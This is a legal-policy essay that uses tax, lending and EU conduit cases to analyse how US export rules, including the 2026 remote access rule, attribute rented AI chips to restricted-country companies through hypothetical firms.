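In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), which concerned a company that lasted only days, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by any lawful means. The Court set aside the shareholder's motive and looked at what her company had actually done.

A middle company that takes real risks can survive this scrutiny. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Frank Lyon Co. v. United States* (1978) concerned an Arkansas bank that wanted a new headquarters, but banking regulations kept it from financing one in the usual way. Frank Lyon Company, a distributor of home furnishings, bought the building for up to $7.64 million and leased it back to the bank. Lyon invested $500,000 and borrowed $7.14 million from an insurer. For 25 years, the bank's rent would equal Lyon's loan payments. The bank also paid for repairs, taxes and insurance, and could buy the building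 back at prices that would return Lyon's $500,000 with 6 percent interest.

The IRS argued that Lyon was only a conduit for the bank's payments to the insurer and could not deduct the building's depreciation. The Court disagreed, seven to two. Lyon alone was liable to the insurer if the bank stopped paying, and it had its own business, which the bank had neither created nor financed. Regulators had also insisted on an independent owner. The Court admitted that nobody owned the building "in any simple sense", but found that the capital invested in it was Lyon's.

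In 2010 Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into section 7701(o) of the tax code, separately from the section 7701(e) factors for leases and services. *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026) describes the doctrine's two requirements. A transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it apart from that effect. A transaction that fails either requirement loses its tax benefits.

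The test applies only where the doctrine is "relevant", and judges disagree about when that is. In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), decided by the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, a telecommunications company had restructured its subsidiaries to create $4.8 billion of artificial earnings, which it used to claim a $2.4 billion deduction. It admitted that the steps creating the earnings failed both parts of the test, but argued that the doctrine did not apply because the company had followed the wording of the tax code. A divided court rejected that argument. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) points out that the decision gives no guidance on how to apply the two parts, because the company had admitted failing both.

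The test is easy to adapt to computing power. Suppose ParentCo set up another Japanese company to rent the 600 chips from ResellCo and pass them to SubCo at cost, solely to keep SubCo's name out of ResellCo's files. A regulator could ignore that company because it would have no profit, no risk and no purpose except avoiding the rule. LabCo would easily pass the same test because it employs engineers and earns a fee, so ParentCo can avoid the test by hiring a company with a real business.

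### The true lender cases

Many US states cap interest rates, but federal law lets a bank charge out-of-state borrowers the rate its home state allows. Some lenders therefore pay a bank to issue loans and buy them soon afterwards. Under the "true lender" doctrine, a court can treat the firm that pays the bank as the lender, even if the contract names the bank.

The California lender CashCall worked with two banks in this way until 2008, when regulators pressured the banks to stop. Courts in West Virginia found that CashCall was the true lender. CashCall then made a similar arrangement with Western Sky, a nonbank company formed by a member of the Cheyenne River Sioux Tribe. Western Sky's contracts applied tribal law to loans of up to $10,000 at interest rates of 89 to 169 percent.

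The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued CashCall in 2013. Hudson Cook's *California Federal District Court Adopts Predominant Economic Interest Test* (2016) quotes the trial court's reasoning, in which the most important factor was whether Western Sky had ever put its own money at risk. CashCall deposited enough money to fund two days of lending and bought every Western Sky loan before the borrower had made a payment. It also guaranteed Western Sky at least $100,000 a month and covered its legal costs. The court concluded that CashCall had the predominant economic interest and was the true lender. It was the first federal court to use that test, according to JD Supra's *CashCall Case Brings More Uncertainty*.

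Other courts have been more cautious. Arnold & Porter's *Who's the Lender?* (2016) contrasts the ruling with another from the same federal court that year, which reached the opposite result. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit upheld CashCall's liability in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. CashCall, Inc* (2022) but declined to set a general test for a true lender. It held that the "economic reality" of the loans was enough to show that the tribe had no substantial connection with them. The judges did not consider whether the result would differ if Western Sky had been a bank.

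CashCall still owes $134 million in restitution. Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies lender's cert. petition* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to review that award. The petition was about the right to a jury trial, so the refusal does not settle how to identify a lender.

Two months later, a California court rejected the state financial regulator's claim that Opportunity Financial (OppFi) was the true lender behind loans issued by FinWise, a Utah bank. Business Law Today's *California Court Finalizes Summary Judgment in Favor of OppFi* explains that the regulator had to show the bank was "merely a dummy". FinWise controlled loan approval, lent its own money and bore all the risk when it made each loan. It later sold all but 2 to 5 percent of its right to the borrowers' payments. The regulator appealed in July 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *California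 DFPI Appeals Trial Court Decision Rejecting Its True Lender Theory* (2026).

The OppFi decision shows that the result can depend heavily on when a court measures the economic interest. If the court looks only at the start, LabCo could train a model at its own expense, sell it to ParentCo on completion and remain the only user of the 300 chips. If the court also looks at the end, a company that buys a finished model could become the user of computing done before it had heard of the model. A sensible compromise would count a later sale only if the parties had agreed or planned it before the training ended.

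### Conduit companies

European tax law has a more detailed test for companies that merely pass something on. In several cases, Danish companies had paid interest or dividends to companies elsewhere in the EU. EU law exempts many such payments from tax in the payer's country. The Danish authorities refused the exemption because they believed the recipients were passing the money to owners outside the EU.

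The EU's Court of Justice held in *N Luxembourg 1* and *T Danmark* in February 2019 that national authorities must refuse the exemption when companies abuse it. Signs of abuse include a recipient that passes on nearly all the money soon after receiving it, keeps an insignificant profit and has no other activity. A court can also examine the company's management, staff, premises and costs. The duty to pass the money on need not appear in a contract if the company was never free in practice to use the money.

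A reseller would look like a conduit if it had no technical staff, earned almost nothing and rented chips only after one customer had agreed to take them all. ResellCo does not fit this description because it rents 300 of its 1,200 chips to customers unrelated to ParentCo. But a regulator could separately examine the 600 chips it supplies to SubCo, since a real company can act as a conduit in one transaction.

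The analogy is weaker once the regulator has decided to disregard the reseller. The Court of Justice held that tax authorities can refuse the exemption without identifying who ultimately benefits from the money. This works when the only consequence is that a company pays the ordinary tax, but a regulator that attributes computing power has to name another party.

There is also the opposite danger of looking no further than ResellCo because it is a genuine business. A tax official may have no reason to go further, but SubCo uses its 600 chips whether ResellCo is a shell or a thriving business. The conduit test helps decide whether ResellCo's claims about itself are credible, but a finding that ResellCo is genuine should not protect whoever is behind it.

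### Five questions for a computing contract

The tax and lending cases suggest five questions about who has the economic interest in rented chips. The answers below assume that SubCo trains a model for its own business and that LabCo assigns its model to ParentCo.

| Question | SubCo's 600 chips | LabCo's 300 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for idle capacity? | SubCo if it reserved the chips, ResellCo if SubCo rents by the hour | LabCo if it reserved the chips, unless ParentCo reimburses it |
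| Who bears cost overruns? | SubCo, unless ParentCo has promised to cover them | LabCo under a fixed price, ParentCo if it pays LabCo's costs plus a fee |
| Who owns the weights? | SubCo | ParentCo |
| Who earns the revenue from the model? | SubCo | ParentCo |
| Does the intermediary have other business? | Yes, ResellCo has unrelated customers | Depends on whether LabCo has other clients |

One company can bear the risk of using LabCo's chips while another takes the gain. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 300 chips cost about $2.6 million for six months. If a failed run adds three months, the cost rises by $1.3 million. The increase comes out of LabCo's profit if the contract sets a fixed price, and ParentCo pays it if the contract covers costs plus a fee, but ParentCo gets the same model under both contracts.

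The trial court in CashCall focused on risk. A regulator that did the same could reach opposite results for these two contracts, which would make little sense if the rule is meant to keep a capability from ParentCo. Ownership of the weights should matter most under such a rule, but evidence about risk would still help show whether LabCo was developing its own model, as it might claim.

### A take-or-pay contract

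Under a take-or-pay contract, long common in the natural gas trade, a buyer pays for an agreed minimum whether or not it takes delivery.

Suppose SubCo reserves its 600 chips for three years at $2 per chip-hour and must pay for all the hours, whether or not it uses them. It owes ResellCo about $10.5 million a year. ResellCo has promised HostCo $1.80 per chip-hour for the same chips, or about $9.5 million a year, and cannot find another customer for them at short notice. The table compares ResellCo's yearly result under this contract with its result if SubCo paid only for the hours it used.

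| What SubCo does | ResellCo's result under take-or-pay | ResellCo's result under hourly rental |
|---|---|---|
| Uses every hour | $1.1 million profit | $1.1 million profit |
| Uses half the hours | $1.1 million profit | $4.2 million loss |
| Goes bankrupt and pays nothing | $9.5 million loss | $9.5 million loss |

Under the take-or-pay contract, SubCo bears the risk that it will not need the chips. It therefore has the predominant economic interest in all 600 chips, including those it leaves idle. ResellCo still loses heavily if SubCo goes bankrupt, much as Lyon would still have owed the insurer if the bank had stopped paying. This credit risk makes ResellCo a real business but does not give it a stake in what SubCo computes.

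If a clause limited HostCo to whatever SubCo paid, ResellCo would have almost nothing at risk and would resemble Western Sky. If ParentCo also guaranteed SubCo's payments, part of the risk would move to China without any change in who ran the machines. A regulator would therefore need to see the guarantees as well as the rental contract.

Hourly rental exposes a weakness of the test, because ResellCo then bears the risk of idle chips even though SubCo can run the same training job. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are similar because they have a short notice period. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find another use for the chips, even though Anthropic had decided what they computed until then.

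The test also works badly when someone else uses the spare hours. If SubCo reserved 600 chips but let a university use half of them, SubCo would still bear the cost of the whole reservation. Counting all 600 chips as SubCo's would make sense for a limit on reserved capacity, but not for a record of who trained which model. A barred company could also get computing power this way if an unrelated firm paid for the reservation and gave it the unused time. Payment for idle capacity is therefore better evidence of who has computing power available than of who has used it.

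### Lenders and investors

Economic interest can also extend to parties that take no part in the computing. If HostCo's 2,000 chips cost $25,000 each and a bank lent it $40 million of the $50 million price, the bank would have more money at risk than HostCo's shareholders. The bank could lose most of its loan if customers stopped renting the chips and their resale value fell, but it would not be the user in any ordinary sense.

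A test based on gain alone would be broader still. LabCo's shareholders profit if its models sell, and a pension fund may profit from owning shares in those shareholders. A cloud provider that owns shares in a customer gains from both the rent and the customer's success. Counting all of them as users would attribute the same chips to dozens of parties, most of which could neither stop a training run nor receive the model.

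Lawmakers could narrow the test by counting only an interest in the computing itself, such as a right to machine time, to the weights or to control over how others use the model. The test would then exclude the bank, which receives only money, and a company that took all the profit from SubCo's model but had no access to it. That is reasonable for a ban on acquiring a capability, but lawmakers who wanted to stop barred companies from earning money from American chips would have to count profits too.

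### Rules and standards

Even a narrower test would leave companies unsure of their position, since a regulator would weigh several facts after they had signed the contract. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when officials decide what the law requires. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles this before people act, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to settle it afterwards.

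Kaplow argued that the choice between a rule and a standard depends partly on how often the situation arises. A rule costs more to write, but officials do the work only once. Under a standard, every company must predict how a court will decide. Suppose a precise rule on computing contracts costs $5 million to develop, and legal advice costs $1,000 per contract under the rule and $50,000 under a standard. The rule becomes cheaper overall after a little more than 100 contracts. This favours a rule for ordinary cloud rentals, which number in the thousands, and makes a standard more affordable for the few very large ones.

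The tax cases show why companies worry about open-ended legal tests. The penalty for a transaction without economic substance is 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose it, and acting in good faith is generally no defence. Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* warns that *Liberty Global* provides no clear method for deciding when the doctrine applies. According to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*, an industry group supporting the company argued that taxpayers could face these penalties without fair notice. In August 2026, the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case (*Liberty Global v. United States*, 2026). Judge Eid and two colleagues dissented, objecting that the majority's approach left too much to courts and the government.

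Companies can draft contracts to get around fixed rules. In 2020 the US regulator of national banks adopted a rule that treated a bank as having made a loan if the contract named it as the lender or if it funded the loan. Critics objected that high-interest lenders could satisfy the rule by paying a bank to be named as the lender, and Congress repealed it in 2021. A rule that attributed chips to whoever paid for idle capacity would be just as easy to get around. ParentCo could have SubCo rent by the hour and pay ResellCo a slightly higher price for taking the risk that the chips sit idle.

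CashCall's experience also suggests that an open test can be fairly predictable in a clear case. Before the lawsuit, a legal scholar told the company that its plan "should work but likely won't". Other lawyers were more confident, and partly for that reason the Ninth Circuit let stand a finding that CashCall had not been reckless at first. The court held that CashCall became reckless in September 2013, after legal warnings had accumulated. A law on computing power could likewise reserve its heaviest penalties for companies that knew of the risk or ignored it, which would answer much of the objection about fair notice.

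Another solution is a safe harbour, a set of fixed conditions that protects a company that meets them. In 1975 the IRS published conditions under which it would confirm in advance that a company leasing out equipment was the equipment's owner for tax purposes. The company had to invest at least 20 percent of the cost, and its customer could not lend it money or guarantee its debts. A company that fails such a condition can still persuade a court, as Lyon did after investing less than 7 percent of the building's price.

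A safe harbour for resellers could require the reseller to bear a minimum share of the risk of idle capacity, have several unrelated customers and hold no guarantee from the customer's owners. Regulators would not treat a reseller that met these conditions as a conduit, and one that fell short could still defend its contract on the facts. The protection should cover only the reseller's own status. Otherwise ParentCo could get access to the same chips through any reseller that met the conditions.

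## The US remote access rule and computing done on another's behalf

LabCo is a genuine laboratory and ResellCo a genuine reseller, so a regulator cannot disregard either as a conduit. To cover ParentCo, lawmakers need a rule on computing that other companies do for it. US export control has had such a rule since 19 November 2026, when the remote access rule took effect. The rule departs from BIS's long-held position that rented computing power was a service outside its regulations.

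### The advisory opinions on cloud computing

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which control exports of goods, software and technical information. In October 2008 a company asked whether the regulations applied to cloud computing and to grid computing, which pools scattered computers over the internet. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity was a service outside the regulations, because the supplier shipped or transmitted no commodity, software or technology to the user. If the supplier also sent the customer controlled software or manuals, that would be an export.

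BIS also considered who exports the results when a foreign customer downloads them. It found that the customer receives the primary benefit of the transaction, so the provider was not the exporter. This reasoning is a version of the economic-interest test. The provider also did not have to ask about its customers' nationality.

A provider that was a US person still could not knowingly help to develop missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. That ban covered services as well as goods.

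Exporters had shipped some computers without a licence, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even remotely. The condition still applied if the new owner used the computer to provide a service, although the regulations did not cover the service itself. But BIS made an exception for clouds in which a customer's work could run on any of many machines and nobody could tell which. A customer could therefore avoid the restriction by using pooled capacity, much as a large user of shared chips avoids the accounting test for leases.

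Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS reaffirmed its position in 2014. In several opinions, BIS also found no export when a company let foreigners use software on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. All these opinions depended on what was delivered. SubCo sends data to a chip in Japan and gets a trained model back, but it never receives the chip.

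### Chips exported "for an entity"

In October 2023 BIS tightened its controls on AI chips, partly to stop Chinese companies from buying them through foreign subsidiaries and branches. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes a worldwide licence requirement for chips going "to or for" a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under US arms embargo. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023.

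One of these controls, section 744.23(a)(3), applies to chips exported "for an entity" of this kind. It clearly covered a chip shipped to SubCo in Japan, because SubCo's parent is Chinese. It was much less clear whether a chip shipped to HostCo and then rented to SubCo was also "for" SubCo. According to the National Law Review (2026), the 2023 rule did not expressly cover computing power delivered to China as a service. BIS seemed unsure how far its controls extended, since it used the same rulemaking to ask the public how it might deal with Chinese customers of infrastructure as a service.

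On 13 May 2025, BIS warned in a policy statement that training AI models "for or on behalf of" companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries might require a licence. The warning covered sellers that exported chips to a cloud provider for this purpose, providers that switched chips they already held to such training, and US persons who supported the training. BIS separately announced the same day that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had adopted that January.

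The policy statement therefore covered cases where one company trains a model for another, but it required a licence only if there was knowledge that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The remote access rule dropped this condition, which LabCo's work would not have met if ParentCo had ordered a model for translating contracts.

### The licence requirement in section 744.24

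Section 744.24, the rule's central provision, requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP (the US measure of chip capacity) to or for companies from restricted countries. The requirement also covers related software and technology. The restricted countries are Macau and 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

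The customer's remote access determines whether a licence is necessary, but the licence still applies to the hardware, for exporting the chips or changing their use. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) presents the new control as a logical extension of the old ones. Companies from restricted countries already could not receive these chips without a licence, so BIS argues that they should not be able to reach large numbers of them over a network either.

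Because the regulations apply to the chips wherever they are, HostCo has to comply even though it is a Japanese company with no American owner. US export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that companies may not rely on this exemption if they have reason to know of the prohibited use. A server maker in Taiwan therefore could not avoid the control by putting an Nvidia chip into its own machine.

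As the National Law Review points out, the rule does not cover chips in American data centres, because nobody has exported them. SubCo could rent the same amount of computing power in Texas without triggering section 744.24. This exclusion follows from the use of export law, but it is odd for a rule meant to keep computing power from certain companies. The 2024 KYC proposal would have covered American data centres, but mainly to identify customers rather than refuse them.

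The threshold is low for current hardware. Five racks of Nvidia's GB200 system are enough to exceed it, according to a calculation in the National Law Review. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let exporters send each customer more than twice the threshold amount of computing power every year without a licence. However, that limit applied to chips shipped to a customer, while the new rule's threshold applies to access to chips that may have been in place for years.

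The regulations' usual licence exceptions are not available, but BIS will consider applications case by case. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), BIS is therefore open to granting licences but has not explained which factors it will consider. HostCo could not tell a customer how likely approval was or which contract changes would help.

### Linked data centres

The rule adds up a customer's access across "linked data centres", which prevents an operator from staying below the threshold by dividing the customer's chips among several buildings. Wiley quotes the definition, which covers facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". The link can be digital, so the buildings don't need a dedicated cable between them.

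Suppose HostCo had a second data centre in Osaka and used one scheduler to assign jobs to both. If SubCo rented 400 H100s at each site, HostCo would have to count all 800, which exceeds the threshold. If SubCo instead rented 400 H100s from HostCo and 400 from a competitor with separate systems, the two data centres would probably not be linked, because the providers don't share work.

The result is less certain if SubCo connects the two sets of chips itself. A developer with the right software can spread jobs across several providers, as Anthropic does. SubCo could then use the two sets as one, while each provider would see only its own 400 chips. The definition seems to be about how data centres operate rather than how customers use them. If so, SubCo could divide its work this way. BIS could close the gap by counting chips that a customer links, but a provider would then need to know what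 its competitors were renting to the same customer.

The definition also gives operators a reason to divide up their computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to keep the computing power for restricted-country customers apart from the rest. Separate systems would make it easier to show how much computing power those customers could access, but would be less efficient than a shared pool.

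### Access through a permitted customer

The words "to or for" make ParentCo relevant even though it rents nothing. According to the preamble quoted by Holland & Knight, section 744.24 covers a data centre whose customer is from a permitted country but is training models for a restricted-country company, taking part in such training, or "providing SI models" to that company. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.)

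LabCo's 300 chips therefore count when it trains a model for ParentCo, even if ParentCo leaves all the technical choices to LabCo. LabCo's chips may also have to be added to SubCo's, which fall short of the threshold on their own.

The inclusion of companies that merely provide models is harder to apply. Suppose LabCo trains a model at its own expense, sells it to 100 customers and later adds ParentCo as the 101st. On a broad reading, LabCo is now a customer that provides models to a restricted-country company, and all the chips it rents might count. On a narrower reading, chips count only while LabCo uses them to do work for ParentCo. The narrower reading fits the regulation better, because section 744.24 concerns giving access to computing power "to or for" a company, and training that finished before ParentCo became a customer did not give it that access.

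It is similarly unclear whether the rule covers customers of LabCo's online service. If ParentCo pays to send questions to LabCo's model, LabCo arguably provides it with a model, but ParentCo cannot choose what software the chips run. BIS wants to prevent both training and running advanced models, so it could have good reason to include very large customers of such services. But if it included every customer, the legal treatment of a laboratory's whole cluster would depend on whether the laboratory had even one small Chinese subscriber.

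These details come from BIS's preamble to the rule, not from the section's text, and a court might give the preamble less weight. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the licence requirement more narrowly than the preamble does, as applying when remote access "is being used to train or supply models" for restricted companies. That wording would exclude LabCo's chips once they were being used for other work.

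The same rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exports of the most advanced models' weights, a control BIS had never enforced. The US government can therefore require a licence for the chips that train ParentCo's model, but it no longer has that specific control on exports of weights.

### Knowledge and the duty to ask

An exporter needs a licence under section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. BIS pointed out in its 2009 opinion that the regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. A seller that received an email about HostCo's plan to rent 900 chips to Chinese subsidiaries could not use the lack of a signed contract to argue that it didn't know.

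BIS added a duty to ask questions because an exporter could otherwise avoid knowledge by not asking. The exporter must obtain enough information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The data centre is expected to find out whether persons located or headquartered in a restricted country directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. The National Law Review describes these checks as two layers deep, because the exporter must know its customer's customers. It also quotes BIS's reason for including ownership, which was to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

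If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of the restricted use. The seller can rebut this presumption only by resolving the doubt before it ships. This reverses the usual incentive not to ask, because a seller that knows nothing about HostCo's customers is now worse off than one that has asked and received a credible answer.

Suppose a distributor wants to sell HostCo another 500 chips. HostCo can describe the companies that rent from it directly, but it needs ResellCo's help with the others:

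| Party | What it can tell the next party | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| LabCo | That it is training a model for ParentCo | What else ParentCo has arranged through SubCo |
| ResellCo | That it rents to SubCo and LabCo, and who owns them | Who ordered LabCo's model |
| HostCo | What ResellCo tells it, and its own customers | Anything that ResellCo keeps back |
| Distributor | What HostCo tells it | Anything missing from HostCo's records |

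Asking customers who owns them would reveal that SubCo's parent is ParentCo. It would not reveal that LabCo is working for ParentCo, because LabCo is independent and nobody in China owns or controls it. The checks that the rule expressly describes are therefore narrower than the prohibition. To discover LabCo's work for ParentCo, ResellCo would have to ask LabCo whom it trains models for, and LabCo may have promised to keep that secret.

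WilmerHale concludes that suppliers will have to examine these more distant customers more closely. HostCo would probably require every reseller to ask about outside work and pass on the answers. It could not confirm the answers from its own equipment, but even a false declaration would show that HostCo had asked. The presumption also gives HostCo a strong commercial reason to cooperate, since a data centre that cannot account for its customers may be unable to buy new chips.

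Accounts of the rule differ on which customers it restricts. Jones Day includes entities located in China or another restricted country and entities owned or controlled by persons there. BIS's own summary limits the licence requirement to companies that are headquartered in a restricted country or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. Jones Day's wider description matches the questions that data centres must ask. Holland & Knight treat this as a sign that BIS reads "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership, which matters for joint ventures and minority investors. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious seller would investigate any significant Chinese ownership, even if no licence turned out to be needed.

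BIS can also require a licence regardless of what a company knows. It does so by informing the company that particular items need a licence because there is an unacceptable risk that they will be put to the restricted use.

### Changes of use after delivery

A check at the time of sale would have limited use if HostCo could buy chips for Japanese universities and rent them to SubCo a year later. BIS addresses this through its definition of an in-country transfer. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company* (2026) explains that the term covers any change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, even if the item never moves.

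Under the remote access rule, a data centre makes such a transfer when it starts giving restricted-country companies more than the threshold amount of computing power. The data centre needs a licence before it starts, even though the chips stay in the same rack, and American ownership does not exempt it. WilmerHale adds that the licence requirement applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

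BIS places this duty on the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". With this wording, BIS does not have to decide in advance who holds the chips, but several companies may fit it. If a financing vehicle owned HostCo's chips, the vehicle would be the owner and HostCo the operator. If ResellCo signed the contract that took restricted customers over the threshold, ResellCo might be the party making the transfer, and HostCo might not hear of it for weeks. The companies would have to agree by contract which of them applies for the licence, and that contract would not necessarily protect the others from BIS enforcement.

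According to the National Law Review, a seller that makes a sale without a licence must now tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will require authorisation, and that the recipient must follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers. This partly answers the objection that a foreign operator might never hear of an American rule, but operators that bought their chips before November 2026 received no such warning.

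Companies can also face penalties for causing transfers that others carry out. In January 2026 BIS announced a $1.5 million settlement with the German company Exyte over 13 violations. Exyte's Chinese affiliate had arranged for unrelated local distributors to deliver industrial parts to a plant of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. BIS charged Exyte with causing these transfers, which required a licence. By the same reasoning, BIS might pursue a customer that induced a data centre to make an unlicensed change of use, if the customer had assets or business within reach of US law.

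### Services that existed before the rule

The definition of a transfer works poorly for a data centre that was already serving restricted-country companies. If HostCo gave them more than 12 million aggregate TPP before the rule appeared and continued afterwards, no chip moved and no use changed. BIS has therefore set a separate deadline for such data centres, which must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date (by 17 February 2027) or "face future export restrictions".

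WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition such a licence would lift. Instead of facing an ordinary penalty, a data centre without a licence might keep its existing chips running but find that nobody may sell it new ones. That would be a much more serious threat to a company that replaces its chips every few years than to one that planned to close when its current contracts ended.

It is also unclear what happens to an operator that applies in December and has heard nothing by the deadline. Legal 500 lists this among the rule's unresolved questions. Under a strict reading, HostCo must have the licence by 17 February, so it would have to suspend customers because of a delay it could not control. BIS could solve this by letting operators continue while it considers applications filed on time.

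### The exception for recommender systems

No licence is needed if the data centre gives restricted-country companies computing power only for "commercial recommender systems" and the required report goes to BIS. These systems suggest products, services or content based on what users have looked at or bought. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models.

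This exception depends on what the computing is for, while the rest of the rule depends mainly on who the customer is and how much computing power is involved. A Chinese online retailer could therefore rent thousands of chips in Japan to rank its goods, but a Chinese laboratory of the same size would need a licence for the same chips.

To qualify for the exception, a system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things to users. According to WilmerHale, the definition excludes any system that also generates new content. A retailer would lose the exception if it used its ranking model to write product descriptions, or if it lent a few chips to its research department at night.

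HostCo cannot tell from a customer's name or monthly bill whether the customer is training a recommender or a language model, because both can keep the same chips busy for the same number of hours. It would need to rely on the customer's declaration, inspect the customer's software, or offer a service that runs only recommenders. Relying on a declaration takes little effort but is easy to abuse, and the other two options would require customers to accept much closer supervision than in ordinary infrastructure rental.

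### The majority user under the 2023 control

Alongside the new section, BIS explained how it interprets section 744.23(a)(3), which controls chips exported "for an entity". According to Holland & Knight, BIS considers a chip to be for a restricted-country company if that company bought it, directly or indirectly, or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre's capacity. BIS defines "primary" as more than 50 percent of total compute.

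This reading depends on a customer's share of the data centre, while the new section 744.24 depends on the amount of computing power, so each covers cases that the other misses.

| | Section 744.23(a)(3), as BIS reads it | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 17 November 2023 | 19 November 2026 |
| Test for remote access | More than 50 percent of the data centre's computing power | More than 12 million aggregate TPP |
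| SubCo rents all of a data centre with 100 H100s | Covered | Not covered |
| SubCo rents 2,000 of a data centre's 10,000 H100s | Not covered | Covered |

In the test case, SubCo has 30 percent of HostCo's chips. Even with LabCo's share added, ParentCo's side would have less than half, so the older control would not cover HostCo.

A company's share of a data centre's chips is a poor measure of the capability it gains. SubCo's 2,000 chips in the larger data centre could do 20 times the work of the 100 chips in the smaller one. An operator could also reduce SubCo's share by adding chips for other customers, without taking anything away from SubCo. A majority share is better evidence of why someone bought the chips. If an operator bought 100 chips and rented all of them to SubCo from the first day, it is reasonable to infer that the operator bought them for SubCo.

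That inference depends on what the exporter knew when it shipped the chips. If a customer's share grew to 51 percent two years later, that would not show that the original sale was for its benefit. BIS would have to treat the growth as a change of end use, and it might be hard to establish from old records when the share passed 50 percent.

### The dispute over past rentals

BIS presents the 50 percent test as an explanation of existing law. In its view, the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments in which the restricted company was the recipient or end user. It advises companies that violated the control under this explanation to disclose the violation voluntarily. A data centre could therefore have broken the law since 2023 by doing something its lawyers had told it was allowed.

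Lawyers disagree about how clear the earlier rules were. Wiley says flatly that US export controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access in places where the chips themselves would need a licence. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says more cautiously that the rules "arguably did not prevent" it. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments significant but contestable.

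BIS's best argument rests on the word "for". The 2023 controls covered chips going "to or for" a restricted company, so "for" must cover cases that "to" does not. Chips in a data centre that a Chinese company commissions, pays for and fills with its own work are quite naturally described as "for" that company. The 2009 opinion does not fully rebut this argument, because BIS was asked there about a service, whereas section 744.23 restricts the export of a chip. BIS also held in that opinion that conditions on an exported computer could continue to apply when its owner used it to supply an unregulated service, and warned that different facts could lead to different obligations.

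The companies' case is stronger for ordinary rentals. BIS had told providers they did not need to ask about nationality, so many had no reason to keep the records that a 50 percent test requires. In 2023 it asked for suggestions on how to deal with Chinese customers of cloud providers, which suggests it did not think it had already dealt with them. Its May 2025 statement on training for Chinese companies made the licence requirement depend on military or weapons uses. If a licence had already been required whenever a Chinese company was the main remote user, the purpose of its model would not have mattered in those cases. BIS could reply that the statement was not meant to list every control, but a company reading it in 2025 was unlikely to infer a 50 percent limit.

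The Supreme Court's decision in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) also favours the companies. Under it, courts may defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the text is genuinely ambiguous, and not if a new reading would unfairly surprise those who relied on the old one. BIS therefore has a reasonable case against the operator of a data centre built for one Chinese customer, but a much weaker case against a provider whose largest customer happened to pass 50 percent.

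A company that fears it broke the control faces a difficult choice about whether to tell BIS. Voluntary disclosure usually reduces a penalty. BIS still charged Exyte after it disclosed its transfers and cooperated, though the $1.5 million penalty was well below the statutory maximum of about $5.7 million. A data centre that disclosed a possible violation would also give BIS evidence for an interpretation that a court might reject.

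### BIS's authority to control remote access

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items, along with certain activities of US persons, but it does not mention remote access. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule, especially where it seems to regulate a service that a foreign company provides.

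Their main evidence is the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would add remote access to the activities the 2018 act covers. BIS had urged Congress to pass it, apparently because it thought its existing powers were insufficient. The bill has some support in both parties but has not become law.

An unenacted bill is weak evidence of what a statute means, because Congress may fail to pass a bill for many reasons, including a belief that it is unnecessary. An agency may also want clearer powers without conceding that it lacks them. BIS's advocacy for the bill is more informative than the bill's failure, because it shows how the agency saw the risk of relying on the 2018 act.

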